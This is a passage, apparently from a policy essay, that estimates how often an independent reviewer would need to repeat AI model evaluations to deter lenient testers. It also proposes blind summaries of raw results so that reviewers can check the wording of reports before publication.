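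A reviewer would not need to repeat everything. In the earlier example, a lenient tester stood to gain £54,600 and would lose £600,000 if caught, so the chance of being caught has to exceed

54,600 ÷ 600,000 = 9.1%

If the reviewer repeats one evaluation in five, chosen at random after the first team has finished, and notices leniency half of the time, the chance of catching a lenient tester is 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. That is just enough to deter leniency, and it adds eight evaluations in a year with 40. The same chance is too low to deter a tester who already has an offer from the developer and would lose little by disappointing the institute, so an institute might check all the work of people who are about to leave.

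The developer would have to keep the same version of its model available for longer, and the reviewer might need a security clearance. Good reviewers without ties are also scarce, and even someone from an outside group such as METR may share the testers' assumptions.

Checking the wording takes less work and could be done for every report. A reviewer who had not taken part in the test could read the raw results with the developer's name removed and write a one-paragraph summary before seeing the team's version. If the reviewer called a flaw serious and the team had called it "limited", the institute could settle the difference before publication.
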